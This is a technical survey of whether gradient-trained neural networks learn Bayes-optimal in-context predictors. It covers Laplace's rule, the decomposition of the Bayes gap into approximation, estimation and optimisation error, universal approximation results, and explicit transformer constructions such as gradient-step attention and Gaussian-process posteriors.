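# Do gradient-trained networks find Bayes-optimal in-context predictors?

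## The Bayes-optimal predictor and the argument that training finds it

In-context learning is the ability of a neural network to get better at a new task from examples in its input, while its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) stay fixed. For example, a user who gives a large language model a few English words with their French translations, and then one more English word, will usually get the French for it. Researchers also study in-context learning in a more controlled setting. They choose a collection of tasks and assign each a probability. For each training sequence, they draw a hidden task according to these probabilities and use it to generate the sequence. They train a network to predict each observation in the sequence from the ones before it. The probabilities over tasks form the *task distribution*, or prior. The trained network, which maps the observations so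 far to a prediction of the next one, is an *in-context predictor*.

In this setting, the best possible predictor has an exact formula. It is the *posterior predictive*, the average of the predictions under each task, weighted by how probable that task is given the observations so far. It is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no predictor can have a lower expected loss on sequences from the same task distribution. Proving that some choice of weights computes the posterior predictive, or that the weights with the lowest training loss compute it, does not establish that a training run will end at such weights.

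### Coins with an unknown bias

Suppose that for every sequence someone draws a coin's bias θ, its probability of heads, uniformly between 0 and 1, and then tosses that coin repeatedly. The predictor receives the tosses but never θ. If k of the first n tosses came up heads, a coin of bias θ had probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ of producing them. The prior is flat, so by Bayes' rule the posterior density of θ is proportional to the same expression. The probability of heads on the next toss is θ averaged over that posterior:

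P(heads | k heads in n tosses) = ∫ θᵏ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ / ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The standard integral ∫ θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ dθ = a! b! / (a + b + 1)! reduces the ratio to (k + 1)/(n + 2), or in words (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced this rule in the eighteenth century. After heads, heads, tails the two integrals are 1/20 and 1/12, and the prediction is 3/5.

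Predictors are usually compared by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the observation that occurred. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two, and zero gives an infinite loss. After heads, heads, tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 3/5 and has an expected loss of about 0.971 bits on the next toss. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/2 loses exactly 1 bit. The difference is only about 0.029 bits because 3/5 is close to 1/2. After three heads, the correct probability is 4/5 and the difference is 0.278 bits. Under the uniform prior, zero, one, two and three heads in three tosses are equally probable, so the constant predictor loses on average 0.154 bits more than Laplace's rule on the fourth toss.

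The observed frequency k/n does far worse. After a single head, it gives tails a probability of zero, but tails comes next one time in three, so the expected loss is infinite.

The optimal prediction also depends on the prior. Suppose the only coins are one with bias 0.2 and one with bias 0.8, equally common. After heads, heads, tails, the posterior puts weight 0.8 on the second coin, so the prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, instead of 0.6 under the uniform prior. You can't infer the prior from a single sequence, so if a network predicts 0.68 when trained on these two coins and 0.6 when trained on the uniform prior, the difference must have entered its weights during training.

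### Why the posterior predictive minimises the loss

Of a million sequences drawn from the uniform prior, about 83,000 begin with heads, heads, tails, since that opening has probability 1/12. About 50,000 of those continue with heads, so the best single probability of heads to assign to the fourth toss in all 83,000 cases is 3/5, which can be calculated without knowing the individual coins' biases.

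The general proof has the same shape. Write h for the history, x for the next observation, and

p(x | h) = Σ P(τ | h) P(x | τ, h), summed over the tasks τ,

for the posterior predictive. This is also the frequency with which x follows h across sequences whose tasks come from the prior. Let q(x | h) be the prediction of any other predictor. Its expected log loss on the history h is

−Σ p(x | h) log q(x | h) = −Σ p(x | h) log p(x | h) + Σ p(x | h) log [p(x | h) / q(x | h)].

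The first term on the right is the entropy of the next observation, and q does not appear in it. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D(p‖q), a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It cannot be negative. The logarithm is concave, so Σ p log(q/p) ≤ log Σ q ≤ 0, with equality only when q and p agree. On every history that can occur, then, the posterior predictive is the one best answer. Averaging over histories and adding up the positions t in the sequence gives

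Bayes gap = Σₜ E[ D( p(· | h) ‖ q(· | h) ) ],

where the *Bayes gap* is a predictor's expected loss minus that of the Bayes-optimal predictor on the same task distribution. Nothing in the proof requires coins, or observations that are independent given the task. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, use the identity as a measuring instrument: where one can compute the Bayesian answer, the excess loss of a trained network is its average distance from that answer, in bits.

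Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why training does not need the hidden task in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, a DeepMind report on which much of the later literature builds. The training loss depends on the sampled sequences and not on the parameters behind them. Sampling therefore "implicitly marginalizes" over the tasks, which means the averaging happens in the data. They call such data Bayes-filtered, meaning that, given the history, each next observation is a draw from the posterior predictive, even though the program that generated it used one particular coin. The task must be hidden from the network because, if the coin's bias were an input, the best prediction would be the bias itself, and the earlier tosses would not improve it. For the same reason, the network's memory has to start from the same state in every sequence.

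In regression, where the target is a number, researchers often use squared loss. For a target y and a prediction c, the expected loss given the history is

E[(y − c)²] = (E[y] − c)² + Var(y),

so the minimiser is the posterior mean of y. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, write this as risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance, taking the noiseless value of the function as the target. Only the Bayes gap depends on the model. If the quantity to estimate is the coin's bias after heads, heads, tails, the posterior variance is 0.04, which no predictor can avoid, and guessing 1/2 instead of 3/5 adds 0.01.

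Squared loss constrains a predictor less than log loss does, because it determines only the mean of the predictive distribution. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with linear regression in two dimensions and a single observation. Two different priors over the coefficients lead to the same posterior mean, and so to the same mean prediction for a new input, but one prior gives a predictive distribution with one peak and the other gives a distribution with two. A network could therefore match the mean perfectly even if any error bars extracted from it were those of the wrong prior.

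### Networks and gradient descent

Two kinds of network dominate this literature. A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one observation at a time and carries a memory state s, a list of numbers. At each step it computes a prediction and a new state from the current input and the old state:

yₜ = f(xₜ, sₜ₋₁), sₜ = g(xₜ, sₜ₋₁).

The weights determine the functions f and g, which stay the same at every step. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is the most common type of recurrent network. For coins, the state would need to hold the numbers of heads and tails so far. These counts are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the observations that keeps everything relevant to prediction.

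A *transformer* processes the whole history at once instead of keeping a running state of this kind. It turns each observation into a vector, then uses that vector to compute three more, called the query, key and value. At each position, an attention layer takes the inner products of the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, uses the softmax function to convert these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of a key. A small feed-forward network then transforms each output, and the model stacks several such layers. If all the attention weights are equal, and the value is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the attention layer outputs the fraction of heads.

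Training adjusts the weights by *gradient descent*. Starting from random weights w, the algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss L, the direction in which it rises most steeply, and takes a small step the other way:

w ← w − η ∇L(w),

with step size η. In the stochastic version each step uses the loss on a small random batch of sequences. Many of the experiments on in-context prediction, those of Aswadi and colleagues among them, draw a fresh batch at every step and never use a sequence twice. The gradient is then correct on average for the *population loss*, the expected training loss over the whole task distribution, as if data were unlimited.

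The gradient describes how the loss L changes only near the current weights. If L is convex, shaped like a single bowl, small steps downhill are enough to reach the bottom. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in the weights, even though log loss is convex in the predictions. The proof above minimised the loss by choosing the prediction for each history separately, but gradient descent can only change the weights, and every weight affects the predictions for many histories.

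### The argument as four premises

Written out in steps, the case that Ortega and colleagues make for prediction is this:

1. The posterior predictive is the unique minimiser of the population loss.
2. The architecture can *realise* it: some setting of the network's weights computes it.
3. The training data determine it: there are enough tasks and sequences that the weights with the lowest training loss also have nearly the lowest population loss.
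4. The optimiser reaches weights with the lowest training loss, or others about as good.

If all four premises hold, the trained network's predictions approximate the posterior predictive. Premise 1 is the theorem just proved, which establishes uniqueness only for histories that can occur. The other three are claims about a particular network, dataset and training run, and the theorem does not support them.

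Ortega and colleagues assume for their central result that the number of sampled sequences is large and that training reaches the minimum of the loss. In a footnote they write, "We will avoid discussions of the approximation quality here", adding only that the quality depends on the learning model, in particular on whether the optimum is realisable and how smooth the model is near it. Near the end they call the assumption that training finds the minimiser "a very strong assumption". They say this depends on the model's inductive biases, the smoothness of the loss landscape, the optimiser, the memory capacity and the task class itself. The task class matters because symmetries can reduce the number of cases the network has to learn. For example, there are 2ⁿ possible histories of n coin tosses, but the order of the tosses is irrelevant, so the network has to distinguish only n + 1 counts.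 Without such symmetries, the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

The paper uses "realizable" in two senses. In the problem setup it means that the true task is among those the prior covers. In a later footnote it means that the network can compute the function that minimises the sampled loss. Neither sense quite matches premise 2. With a finite sample, the unrestricted minimiser of the sampled loss is not the posterior predictive. A hundred coin tosses can come out in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, so in a sample of a million sequences nearly every long history that appears does so only once. A predictor that can treat each history separately would achieve the lowest training loss by predicting, with certainty, the toss that followed each of these histories in the sample. The footnote's condition therefore supports the argument only when the sample is so large that the minimiser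 of the sampled loss agrees with the posterior predictive.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) state the condition that the argument needs more clearly in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. They introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which are transformers trained on datasets simulated from a chosen prior to output the posterior predictive in one forward pass. They prove that if some setting of the weights gives the posterior predictive, then the minimiser of the population loss does too. The proof does not show that training gets near this minimiser; the evidence for that comes from their experiments.

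The memorising predictor also shows that premises 2 and 3 are in tension. An architecture flexible enough to compute any function of the history can compute the posterior predictive, but it can also memorise the sample. The data can determine the right predictor only if the architecture or the training algorithm rules out or disfavours most of the alternatives.

Later papers state the argument with varying degrees of caution. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) state it boldly in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, calling in-context learning "a mathematically inevitable consequence of a model's successful minimization" of the prediction loss, whatever the architecture. This is right for minimisers, but whether training will successfully minimise the loss remains uncertain. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via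 Meta-Learning*, state explicitly that the network must be expressive enough and training must fully converge. They say the argument can fail when expressivity or data is limited, optimisation is suboptimal, or inputs are unlike the training data. They also expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they get better. If "better" means a lower population loss, that follows from the identity for the Bayes gap, but how low training will bring the loss remains open. Aswadi and colleagues list the ideal conditions as sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation, and say bluntly, "In practice these conditions fail".

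The argument is still useful because it gives an exact target, and a training run that misses the target must have violated one of the argument's three premises. It also had some early empirical support, from a small LSTM that Ortega and colleagues trained on coin tosses and from broader tests by Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*.

### Three sources of error

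The three uncertain premises correspond to three terms in a formula. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess loss of any learned predictor according to where it arises. Let L be the population loss, p the posterior predictive, a the best predictor the architecture allows, m the one with the lowest training loss, and q the one that training actually returned. Then

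L(q) − L(p) = [L(a) − L(p)] + [L(m) − L(a)] + [L(q) − L(m)].

The left side is the Bayes gap. The first term on the right is the *approximation error*, which remains even with the best weights the architecture allows. The second is the *estimation error*, which comes from training on finitely many tasks and sequences. The third is the *optimisation error*, which comes from training not reaching the minimum of its loss. Bottou and Bousquet also average each term over random draws of the training set.

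A deliberately poor architecture with a single weight illustrates these terms. It outputs the same probability of heads for the fourth toss of a coin whatever the first three tosses were. Its best setting is 1/2, so the approximation error is the 0.154 bits calculated earlier. If the fourth toss is heads in seven of ten training sequences, the training loss is lowest at 0.7. The population loss there is 1.126 bits, compared with 1 bit at 1/2, so the estimation error is 0.126 bits. If gradient descent starts at 1/2 and stops early at 0.6, the population loss is 1.029 bits. The optimisation error is then −0.096 bits, and the total Bayes gap is 0.183 bits.

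The optimisation error is negative because the minimiser of the training loss overfits the sample, and stopping short of it avoided some of that overfitting. Rosenberg (2018) makes the general point in the lecture *Excess Risk Decomposition* that the optimisation error can be negative on the population loss, though never on the training loss. A small Bayes gap therefore doesn't prove that the optimiser found the minimum of its training loss. When every batch is fresh, there is no fixed training set whose minimum could serve as a reference, so it makes more sense to measure the difference between q and a directly, which cannot be negative.

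The terms are hard to measure separately. Where the posterior predictive is computable, an experiment can measure the total gap. But nobody knows how to find the exact minimiser of the training loss for a neural network, as Rosenberg notes, so a and m usually cannot be measured. Even for decision trees on an artificial problem with known probabilities, Rosenberg reports only the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors. For trees of depth 8, that sum falls from 0.061 with 1,024 training points to 0.019 with 8,192.

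Theory often deals with the difficulty by leaving a term out. Wakayama and Suzuki study a simplified transformer whose attention weights are all equal, trained on N sequences of length T. They prove that under squared loss its Bayes gap is at most of the order

r^(−2α/d) + r/(TN) + 1/N,

up to logarithmic factors, where r is the number of features the network computes, d the dimension of one example and α a measure of how smooth the Bayes predictor is. More features shrink the first term, the approximation error, and enlarge the second, which belongs to the estimation error. There is no third kind of error in the bound because the theorem is about the exact minimiser of the training loss. In spite of the title, it does not prove that gradient descent gets there.

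### What the minimum leaves open

Even if a network satisfied all four premises exactly, they would not determine its predictions on every input. Suppose the prior contains only two coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Heads followed by tails then has probability zero, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0, and the network can predict anything after that history and still minimize the loss. Müller and colleagues therefore limit their result to inputs for which the posterior predictive is defined.

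Sequences longer than those in training are a less artificial case. The probability of any sequence of three tosses depends on the prior only through the averages of θ, θ² and θ³. These averages are the same for the uniform prior and for a prior with just two equally common coins, of bias about 0.211 and 0.789. Training on three-toss sequences from either prior therefore gives the same population loss, with the same minimiser. After three heads, however, the probability of a fourth is 4/5 under the uniform prior and 7/9 under the two-coin prior. The prediction a network trained on three tosses makes for a fourth depends on how it generalises. Ortega and colleagues give the same warning about inputs longer than the training sequences.

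The Bayes gap weights each history by its probability, so it constrains a network's predictions on rare histories almost as little as on impossible ones. Under the uniform prior, ten heads followed by ten tails occurs about once in 3.9 million sequences, and the correct prediction after it is 1/2. A network that instead gave tails a probability of 0.9, as if recent tosses counted for more, would add less than a millionth of a bit to its expected loss. Networks can also be given inputs that are not sequences of tosses, and no theorem about the task distribution covers these. Genewein and colleagues feed networks strings of real-valued vectors that correspond to no symbol, and find that carefully tuned strings can steer even untrained networks into predicting well.

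The loss also depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't determine how the network computes them. The method with the fewest states would track what Riechers and colleagues call predictive states, which are groups of histories that imply the same probabilities for the entire future. For coins, each predictive state corresponds to a pair of counts, one for heads and one for tails. Remembering only the next prediction isn't enough. The correct probability of heads is 1/2 both before any toss and after one head and one tail, but another head should raise it to 2/3 in the first case and only to 3/5 in the second. The training loss doesn't favor using fewer states, though. Ortega and colleagues point out that a trained network may keep redundant states, and that training from different random starting weights can produce different internal state machines that make the same predictions. Feder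 and Urbanke, whose transformers come very close to the exact answers for coins, give the same caution about their own results: "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

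## What networks can represent: universal approximation and explicit constructions

For coins with an unknown bias, a single attention head can compute the Bayes-optimal prediction exactly. Put a marker in front of every sequence of tosses. Give heads the value 1, tails the value 0 and the marker the value 1/2, and choose the queries and keys so that the attention score is log 2 for the marker and 0 for every toss. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so the marker counts twice as much as a toss. After k heads in n tosses the output is

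(k × 1 + 2 × 1/2) / (2 + n) = (k + 1)/(n + 2),

which is Laplace's rule, for sequences of any length. If we read the output directly as a probability, the posterior predictive is realisable and the approximation error is zero.

Few task distributions are this easy. For the rest, the evidence that a network can represent the posterior predictive comes from universal approximation theorems, which cover broad classes of functions, and explicit constructions, which give the weights for a particular problem.

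### Universal approximation

George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik proved the classical universal approximation theorems around 1990, for feed-forward networks with one hidden layer. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) summarises them. For every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance ε > 0, some network of this kind comes within ε of the function. The network can depend on both the function and ε, and there is no limit on its width. For in-context prediction, if we fix the number of observations and treat the whole history as one input, the theorems cover any posterior predictive that is a continuous function of that input. However, each length of history may need a different network.

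A recurrent network has to approximate the rule that updates its state. The survey *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that recurrent networks can approximate discrete-time dynamical systems arbitrarily well, under weak assumptions on the functions that update the state and produce the output. A Bayesian predictor that only keeps two counts is such a system. Over long sequences, though, small errors in the update can accumulate. *Metric-Entropy Limits on the Approximation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2024) treats systems with fading memory, in which inputs matter less as they get older. Laplace's rule does not have fading memory, because it counts the first toss as much as the latest. After a million heads and then a thousand tails, the correct probability of heads is still about 0.999, while a predictor that remembered only the last thousand tosses would give about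 0.001. Fading memory suits a different prior, in which the coin's bias drifts over time.

Yun and colleagues prove that, for a fixed context length n, every continuous function from n vectors in a bounded region to n vectors can be approximated by some transformer with an average error of at most ε over that region, for any ε > 0. Each layer needs only two attention heads of dimension one and a feed-forward network with four hidden units. The transformer also needs trainable position encodings, since attention by itself ignores order. Because the error is an average, the network can be badly wrong on a small set of inputs.

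In the proof, only the network's depth grows. Feed-forward layers first round every input to a grid with spacing δ. Attention layers then give each rounded sequence its own numerical code, and more feed-forward layers translate the codes into outputs one at a time. The result is a lookup table of all possible rounded histories, with a depth of the order of n(1/δ)^(dn), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of coordinates per observation. For 20 observations of a single number, rounded to tenths, that is about 2 × 10²¹ layers. Yun and colleagues argue that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case when continuity is the only assumption, because the network must store a separate value for each cell of the grid. Laplace's rule is a posterior predictive far from that worst case, but a theorem about all continuous functions can't take advantage of this.

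Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024), in *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners*, remove the restriction to a fixed context length. They treat the context as a probability distribution over tokens (the vectors that stand for observations), with weight 1/n on each of n tokens. They show that for any continuous function of this distribution and the current token, and any ε, a single transformer approximates the function to within ε on contexts of any length. The embedding dimension and the number of heads depend only on the input and output dimensions, not on ε. The proof gives no bound on the depth or on the size of the feed-forward layers.

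A distribution preserves proportions but not counts. Two heads and one tail give the same distribution as twenty heads and ten tails, but Laplace's rule gives 3/5 for the first and 21/32 for the second. The marker solves this problem too. If m is the marker's share of the tokens and h is the share of heads, Laplace's rule becomes (h + m)/(1 + m), which is continuous, so the theorem applies.

Without a marker or other information about length, a network trained only on sequences of n tosses could learn the right rule for that length, (nf + 1)/(n + 2), where f is the fraction of heads. Given 10n tosses, it would apply the same formula, with n still equal to the training length. Bayes' rule gives this answer if the likelihood is first raised to the power 1/10, which statisticians call an α-posterior with α = 1/10, so the network would give the data too little weight. *Universal priors* (2026)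 reports that a trained transformer behaves like Bayesian inference under α-posteriors on contexts longer than those in training, in a statistical estimation problem where the exact answer is easy to compute for some priors.

The result of Furuya and colleagues is weaker for masked attention, which lets a transformer predict each observation from only the earlier ones. They assign every token a time between 0 and 1 and require neighbouring tokens to differ by at most a constant C times the gap between their times. Suppose n coin tosses are evenly spaced in time, with heads and tails encoded one unit apart. A switch from one to the other then requires C to be at least n, so for any fixed C the theorem covers coin-toss sequences only up to a fixed length.

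Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, give explicit sizes for a narrower class of functions. The context consists of noisy examples of a function f, drawn from a class whose members do not oscillate too quickly (the precise condition bounds their Fourier transforms, weighted by frequency). For each such class, Li and colleagues construct one transformer that works for every f in it. With n examples, r features and L layers, its expected squared error in predicting f is, with high probability over the examples, at most of the order

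√(log n / n) + r/L + (log K)/r,

where K measures the size of the class: it is the number of function–input pairs it takes to have one close to every pair. Halving the error takes about twice as many features, four times as many examples and four times as many layers. The features are fixed functions of the input, the same for all tasks. The layers find the right combination of them for the task at hand by solving a Lasso problem, a linear regression that favours small coefficients.

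Li and colleagues measure the error against f itself, not against the posterior mean. Under squared loss, this error equals the Bayes gap plus the posterior variance, so a bound on it also bounds the Bayes gap for any prior over the class. But the bound is loose. In linear regression with a fixed number of coefficients, the posterior variance typically falls like 1/n, much faster than the bound's √(log n / n), so a network could meet the bound and still make far larger errors than the Bayesian predictor.

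### One attention layer as one gradient step

Explicit constructions can be much smaller because they use the structure of a particular problem. The best-known one is for linear regression. Suppose the context contains n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and we want to fit a weight vector w by reducing the squared error

(1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step of gradient descent from w = 0, with step size η, gives w = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

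w·x = (η/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, observe that *linear self-attention*, an attention layer without the softmax, can compute exactly this sum. Take xᵢ as the key, x as the query and (η/n)yᵢ as the value. The same layer can also replace every yᵢ in the context by the residual yᵢ − w·xᵢ, the part that the first step failed to explain. A second layer then takes a gradient step on the residuals, and so on, with one step per layer.

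A single step is usually not the Bayesian answer. Take one-dimensional inputs, a standard normal prior on w and noise of variance 1. The posterior mean of w is

Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + 1).

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the posterior mean is 8/6. The gradient step multiplies the same numerator by a constant stored in the weights. To match the posterior mean, that constant would have to be 1/6 for these examples but 1/3 for two examples whose inputs are both 1. No choice of weights gives a match for all examples, because the output of a linear attention layer is a polynomial in the examples, while the posterior mean has a denominator that depends on them.

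Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless regression tasks with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs, drawing fresh tasks at every step. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with a well-chosen step size, and had the same loss. Ten noiseless examples in ten dimensions almost always determine the task, so the Bayes-optimal loss is zero and the layer's whole loss is Bayes gap. Training had apparently found the best weights available, so the gap was due to the architecture. With more layers, the trained networks improved on plain gradient descent by also transforming the inputs, which speeds up convergence.

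Similar constructions exist for curves. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses attention layers to compute the powers 1, x, x², … of each input exactly, then a linear attention layer to fit a polynomial to the examples. The depth does not depend on the desired accuracy. The last layer has the same weakness as before, because its weights contain the inverse of the features' average covariance matrix over all contexts, whereas least squares would use the covariance matrix of the current context. The two matrices agree only as the number of examples grows.

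### Choosing among algorithms

The right procedure can also vary from task to task. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and the best penalty depends on the amount of noise. If some tasks are noisier than others, no single penalty suits them all. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), by Bai and colleagues, gives constructions in which a transformer selects an algorithm in context. In what they call post-ICL (in-context learning) validation, the network runs several versions of an algorithm in parallel on part of the context. Later layers compare the results on the remaining examples and use the version with the smallest error. Bai and colleagues support the constructions with experiments on trained transformers.

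Bayes' rule prescribes averaging over the possible tasks rather than selecting one. With the earlier pair of coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, a predictor that selects the likelier coin after heads, heads, tails gives heads a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.68, which raises its expected log loss on the next toss by 0.058 bits. After eight heads and two tails, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are 4,096 to 1, and selecting and averaging give nearly the same answer. So selection can come close to Bayes-optimal once the context is long enough to identify the task, and does worst while several tasks remain plausible.

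### A full posterior predictive for Gaussian processes

The constructions so far output a single number. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) constructs a transformer that outputs a whole distribution, as prior-data fitted networks do. The prior is a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The kernel κ(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the RBF kernel exp(−|x − x′|²/2), which gives nearby inputs similar values.

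After n examples with noise variance σ², the posterior predictive at a new input x is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ:

μ = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y, τ = κ(x, x) + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here y is the vector of observed targets, k is the vector of covariances κ(xᵢ, x) between the examples and the new input, and G is the n × n matrix of covariances among the examples. The hard part is the inverse matrix, which appears twice in the form kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹v, once with v = y and once with v = k.

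Kang and colleagues avoid inverting the matrix by using *Richardson iteration*, an old method for solving linear equations by repeated correction. Every token j carries a running estimate uⱼ, which starts at zero. Each layer changes it to

uⱼ + η Σᵢ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ)(vᵢ − uᵢ) − ησ²uⱼ.

Attention computes the sum, with κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) as the attention weight and the residual vᵢ − uᵢ as the value. A skip connection, which carries a token's current contents past the attention step, supplies the last term. The first layer writes the covariances k into the tokens, and the later layers run the iteration for v = y and v = k in parallel. At the new input, the two estimates converge to the quantities needed to compute μ and τ.

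In the one-dimensional regression above, with kernel κ(x, x′) = xx′, the iteration reduces to a ← a + η(8 − 6a) for the slope a. With η = 0.1, the first three layers give slopes of 0.8, 1.12 and 1.248. The slopes approach 8/6 ≈ 1.333, and each layer removes 60% of the remaining error.

In general, the error after L layers is at most a constant times exp(−(1 − ρ)L), where 1 − ρ = η(λ + σ²) and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of G. The error therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, but the rate 1 − ρ can be tiny. With the RBF kernel, 128 examples and σ² = 0.2, a step size of η = 1/128.2 is safe for every possible context, but it guarantees a rate of only 0.2/128.2. At that rate, reducing the bound by a factor of e takes about 640 layers.

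The last stage turns the two moments into a distribution. A small feed-forward network converts μ and τ into μ/τ and −1/(2τ), the coefficients of t and t² in the logarithm of a normal density at t. The output layer evaluates this quadratic at the midpoints of C bins, and a softmax converts the results into probabilities. Kang and colleagues bound the total variation distance from the true posterior predictive, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Up to constants, the bound is

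exp(−(1 − ρ)L) + δ + 1/C + ε,

where δ is the error of the small feed-forward network and ε the probability that the target falls outside the range of the bins.

The main theorem constructs these weights but doesn't show that training finds them, despite the words "can learn" in the paper's title. Kang and colleagues state that such results "do not imply that standard PFN pretraining necessarily discovers these mechanisms". Their experiments test only a limited version of that question, because they hard-coded the conversion from moments to bins, apart from two learned scaling factors in the more flexible networks, and kept the constructed pattern of zeros in the attention matrices. They trained networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 bins, and the distance from the exact answer fell as either number grew. With depth, it fell roughly as a power law, which is slower than the exponential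 rate in the theorem.

The fixed output stage can represent only normal distributions, up to binning. In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues drew the noise level and the kernel's length scale at random for each task, which makes the true posterior predictive a mixture of normals. The networks' 50% intervals then contained the target 56 to 60% of the time, and their 95% intervals only 93 to 94%. A single normal distribution fitted to a mixture with unequal variances would show the same pattern, because the mixture has a sharper peak and heavier tails. If that is the cause, the miscalibration is approximation error, which more training could not remove.

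### Contexts longer than those in training

In practice, people use these networks on larger datasets than they were trained on. Kang and colleagues cite TabPFNv2, a PFN for tabular data, which was trained on at most 2,048 rows but remains competitive up to 10,000. Their construction suggests when this should work. Richardson iteration converges only if η is below 2/(Λ + σ²), where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of G, and Λ grows in proportion to n. In the regression example, repeating the two data points four times gives n = 8 and Σxᵢ² = 20. With a step size of 0.1, each layer then multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × 21 = −1.1, so the estimates diverge. On very short contexts, the step size is smaller than necessary, and the network has too few layers for the iteration to converge.

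Dividing the attention weights at each token by their sum, as softmax attention does, removes the instability for positive kernels such as RBF. Kang and colleagues show that this amounts to Jacobi preconditioning, a standard rescaling of the equations, and that a single step size then works for every n. They trained 32-layer networks on contexts of 64 to 128 examples and tested them on contexts of 40 to 200. Outside the training range, the error rose sharply without this normalisation but stayed stable with it.

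Even after the rescaling, longer contexts require more depth, because the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows in proportion to n, which slows convergence. Kang and colleagues prove that a depth of order n log(1/ε) is enough for accuracy ε in their construction, but they do not claim that practical PFNs follow this law. In one test, networks trained on contexts of up to 256 examples were given 1,024 examples. Their 90% intervals contained the target 84.8% of the time with 8 layers, 87.7% with 16 and 89.7% with 32.

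In one exception to the trend, a 16-layer network had larger errors than shallower ones on eight-dimensional inputs. Kang and colleagues think training probably failed. A 16-layer network can reproduce an 8-layer one if its extra layers do nothing, so the architecture allowed smaller errors than this training run achieved.

### Limits on memory and size

A recurrent network's fixed-size state can hold all the information needed for optimal prediction when the task distribution has a small sufficient statistic. For example, Bayesian linear regression with five inputs and known noise needs only 20 numbers, regardless of the number of examples. A Gaussian process with the RBF kernel has no such fixed-size summary, because its predictions generally depend on each example separately.

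For example, suppose each sequence consists of m random bits followed by an exact copy of them. The Bayes-optimal predictor has a loss of m bits on the first half and zero on the second. If a network's state can hold only b bits, then at least m − b bits of uncertainty about the string remain halfway through the sequence, and the network's loss on the copy must be at least that large. Its Bayes gap is therefore at least m − b bits, whatever its weights. A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps the whole context available, but Li and colleagues mention proofs that transformers can fail at certain computations, such as parity (whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even).

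Computational hardness limits what networks of any architecture can represent. Suppose the hidden task is a random assignment of true or false to m variables, and the sequence spells out a logical formula and then reveals whether the assignment satisfies it. Just before the answer, the posterior predictive probability that it does is the fraction of all 2ᵐ assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing this fraction exactly would determine whether any assignment satisfies the formula, which is the standard NP-complete problem. If networks whose size grew only polynomially with m could do this for every formula, then every problem in NP would have polynomial-size circuits, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. However, this argument rules out only exact answers, and confusing a probability of 0 with one of 2⁻ᵐ barely affects the loss.

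Cryptography gives cases where every network of moderate size must have a large loss. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that stretches a short random key into a long string of bits, which no efficient test can distinguish from fair coin tosses. Let the hidden task be a 128-bit key and the sequence be the first 1,000 bits of output. There are at most 2¹²⁸ possible sequences, so the Bayes-optimal predictor loses at most 128 bits in total. A network of moderate size that predicted the bits noticeably better than guessing would be such a test. If the generator is secure, every network of moderate size therefore loses at least about 1,000 bits, and its Bayes gap is at least about 870 bits. A large enough network can still represent the posterior predictive by trying all the keys, and universal approximation theorems don't exclude such a network because they place no limit on size.

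### Whether training can reach the weights

Even when a network of reasonable size can represent the posterior predictive, training still has to find suitable weights from a random start, though not one exact setting. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that their construction fixes only certain products of weight matrices, so doubling one product and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. There is therefore a continuum of equally good solutions, but this does not show that gradient descent leads to any of them.

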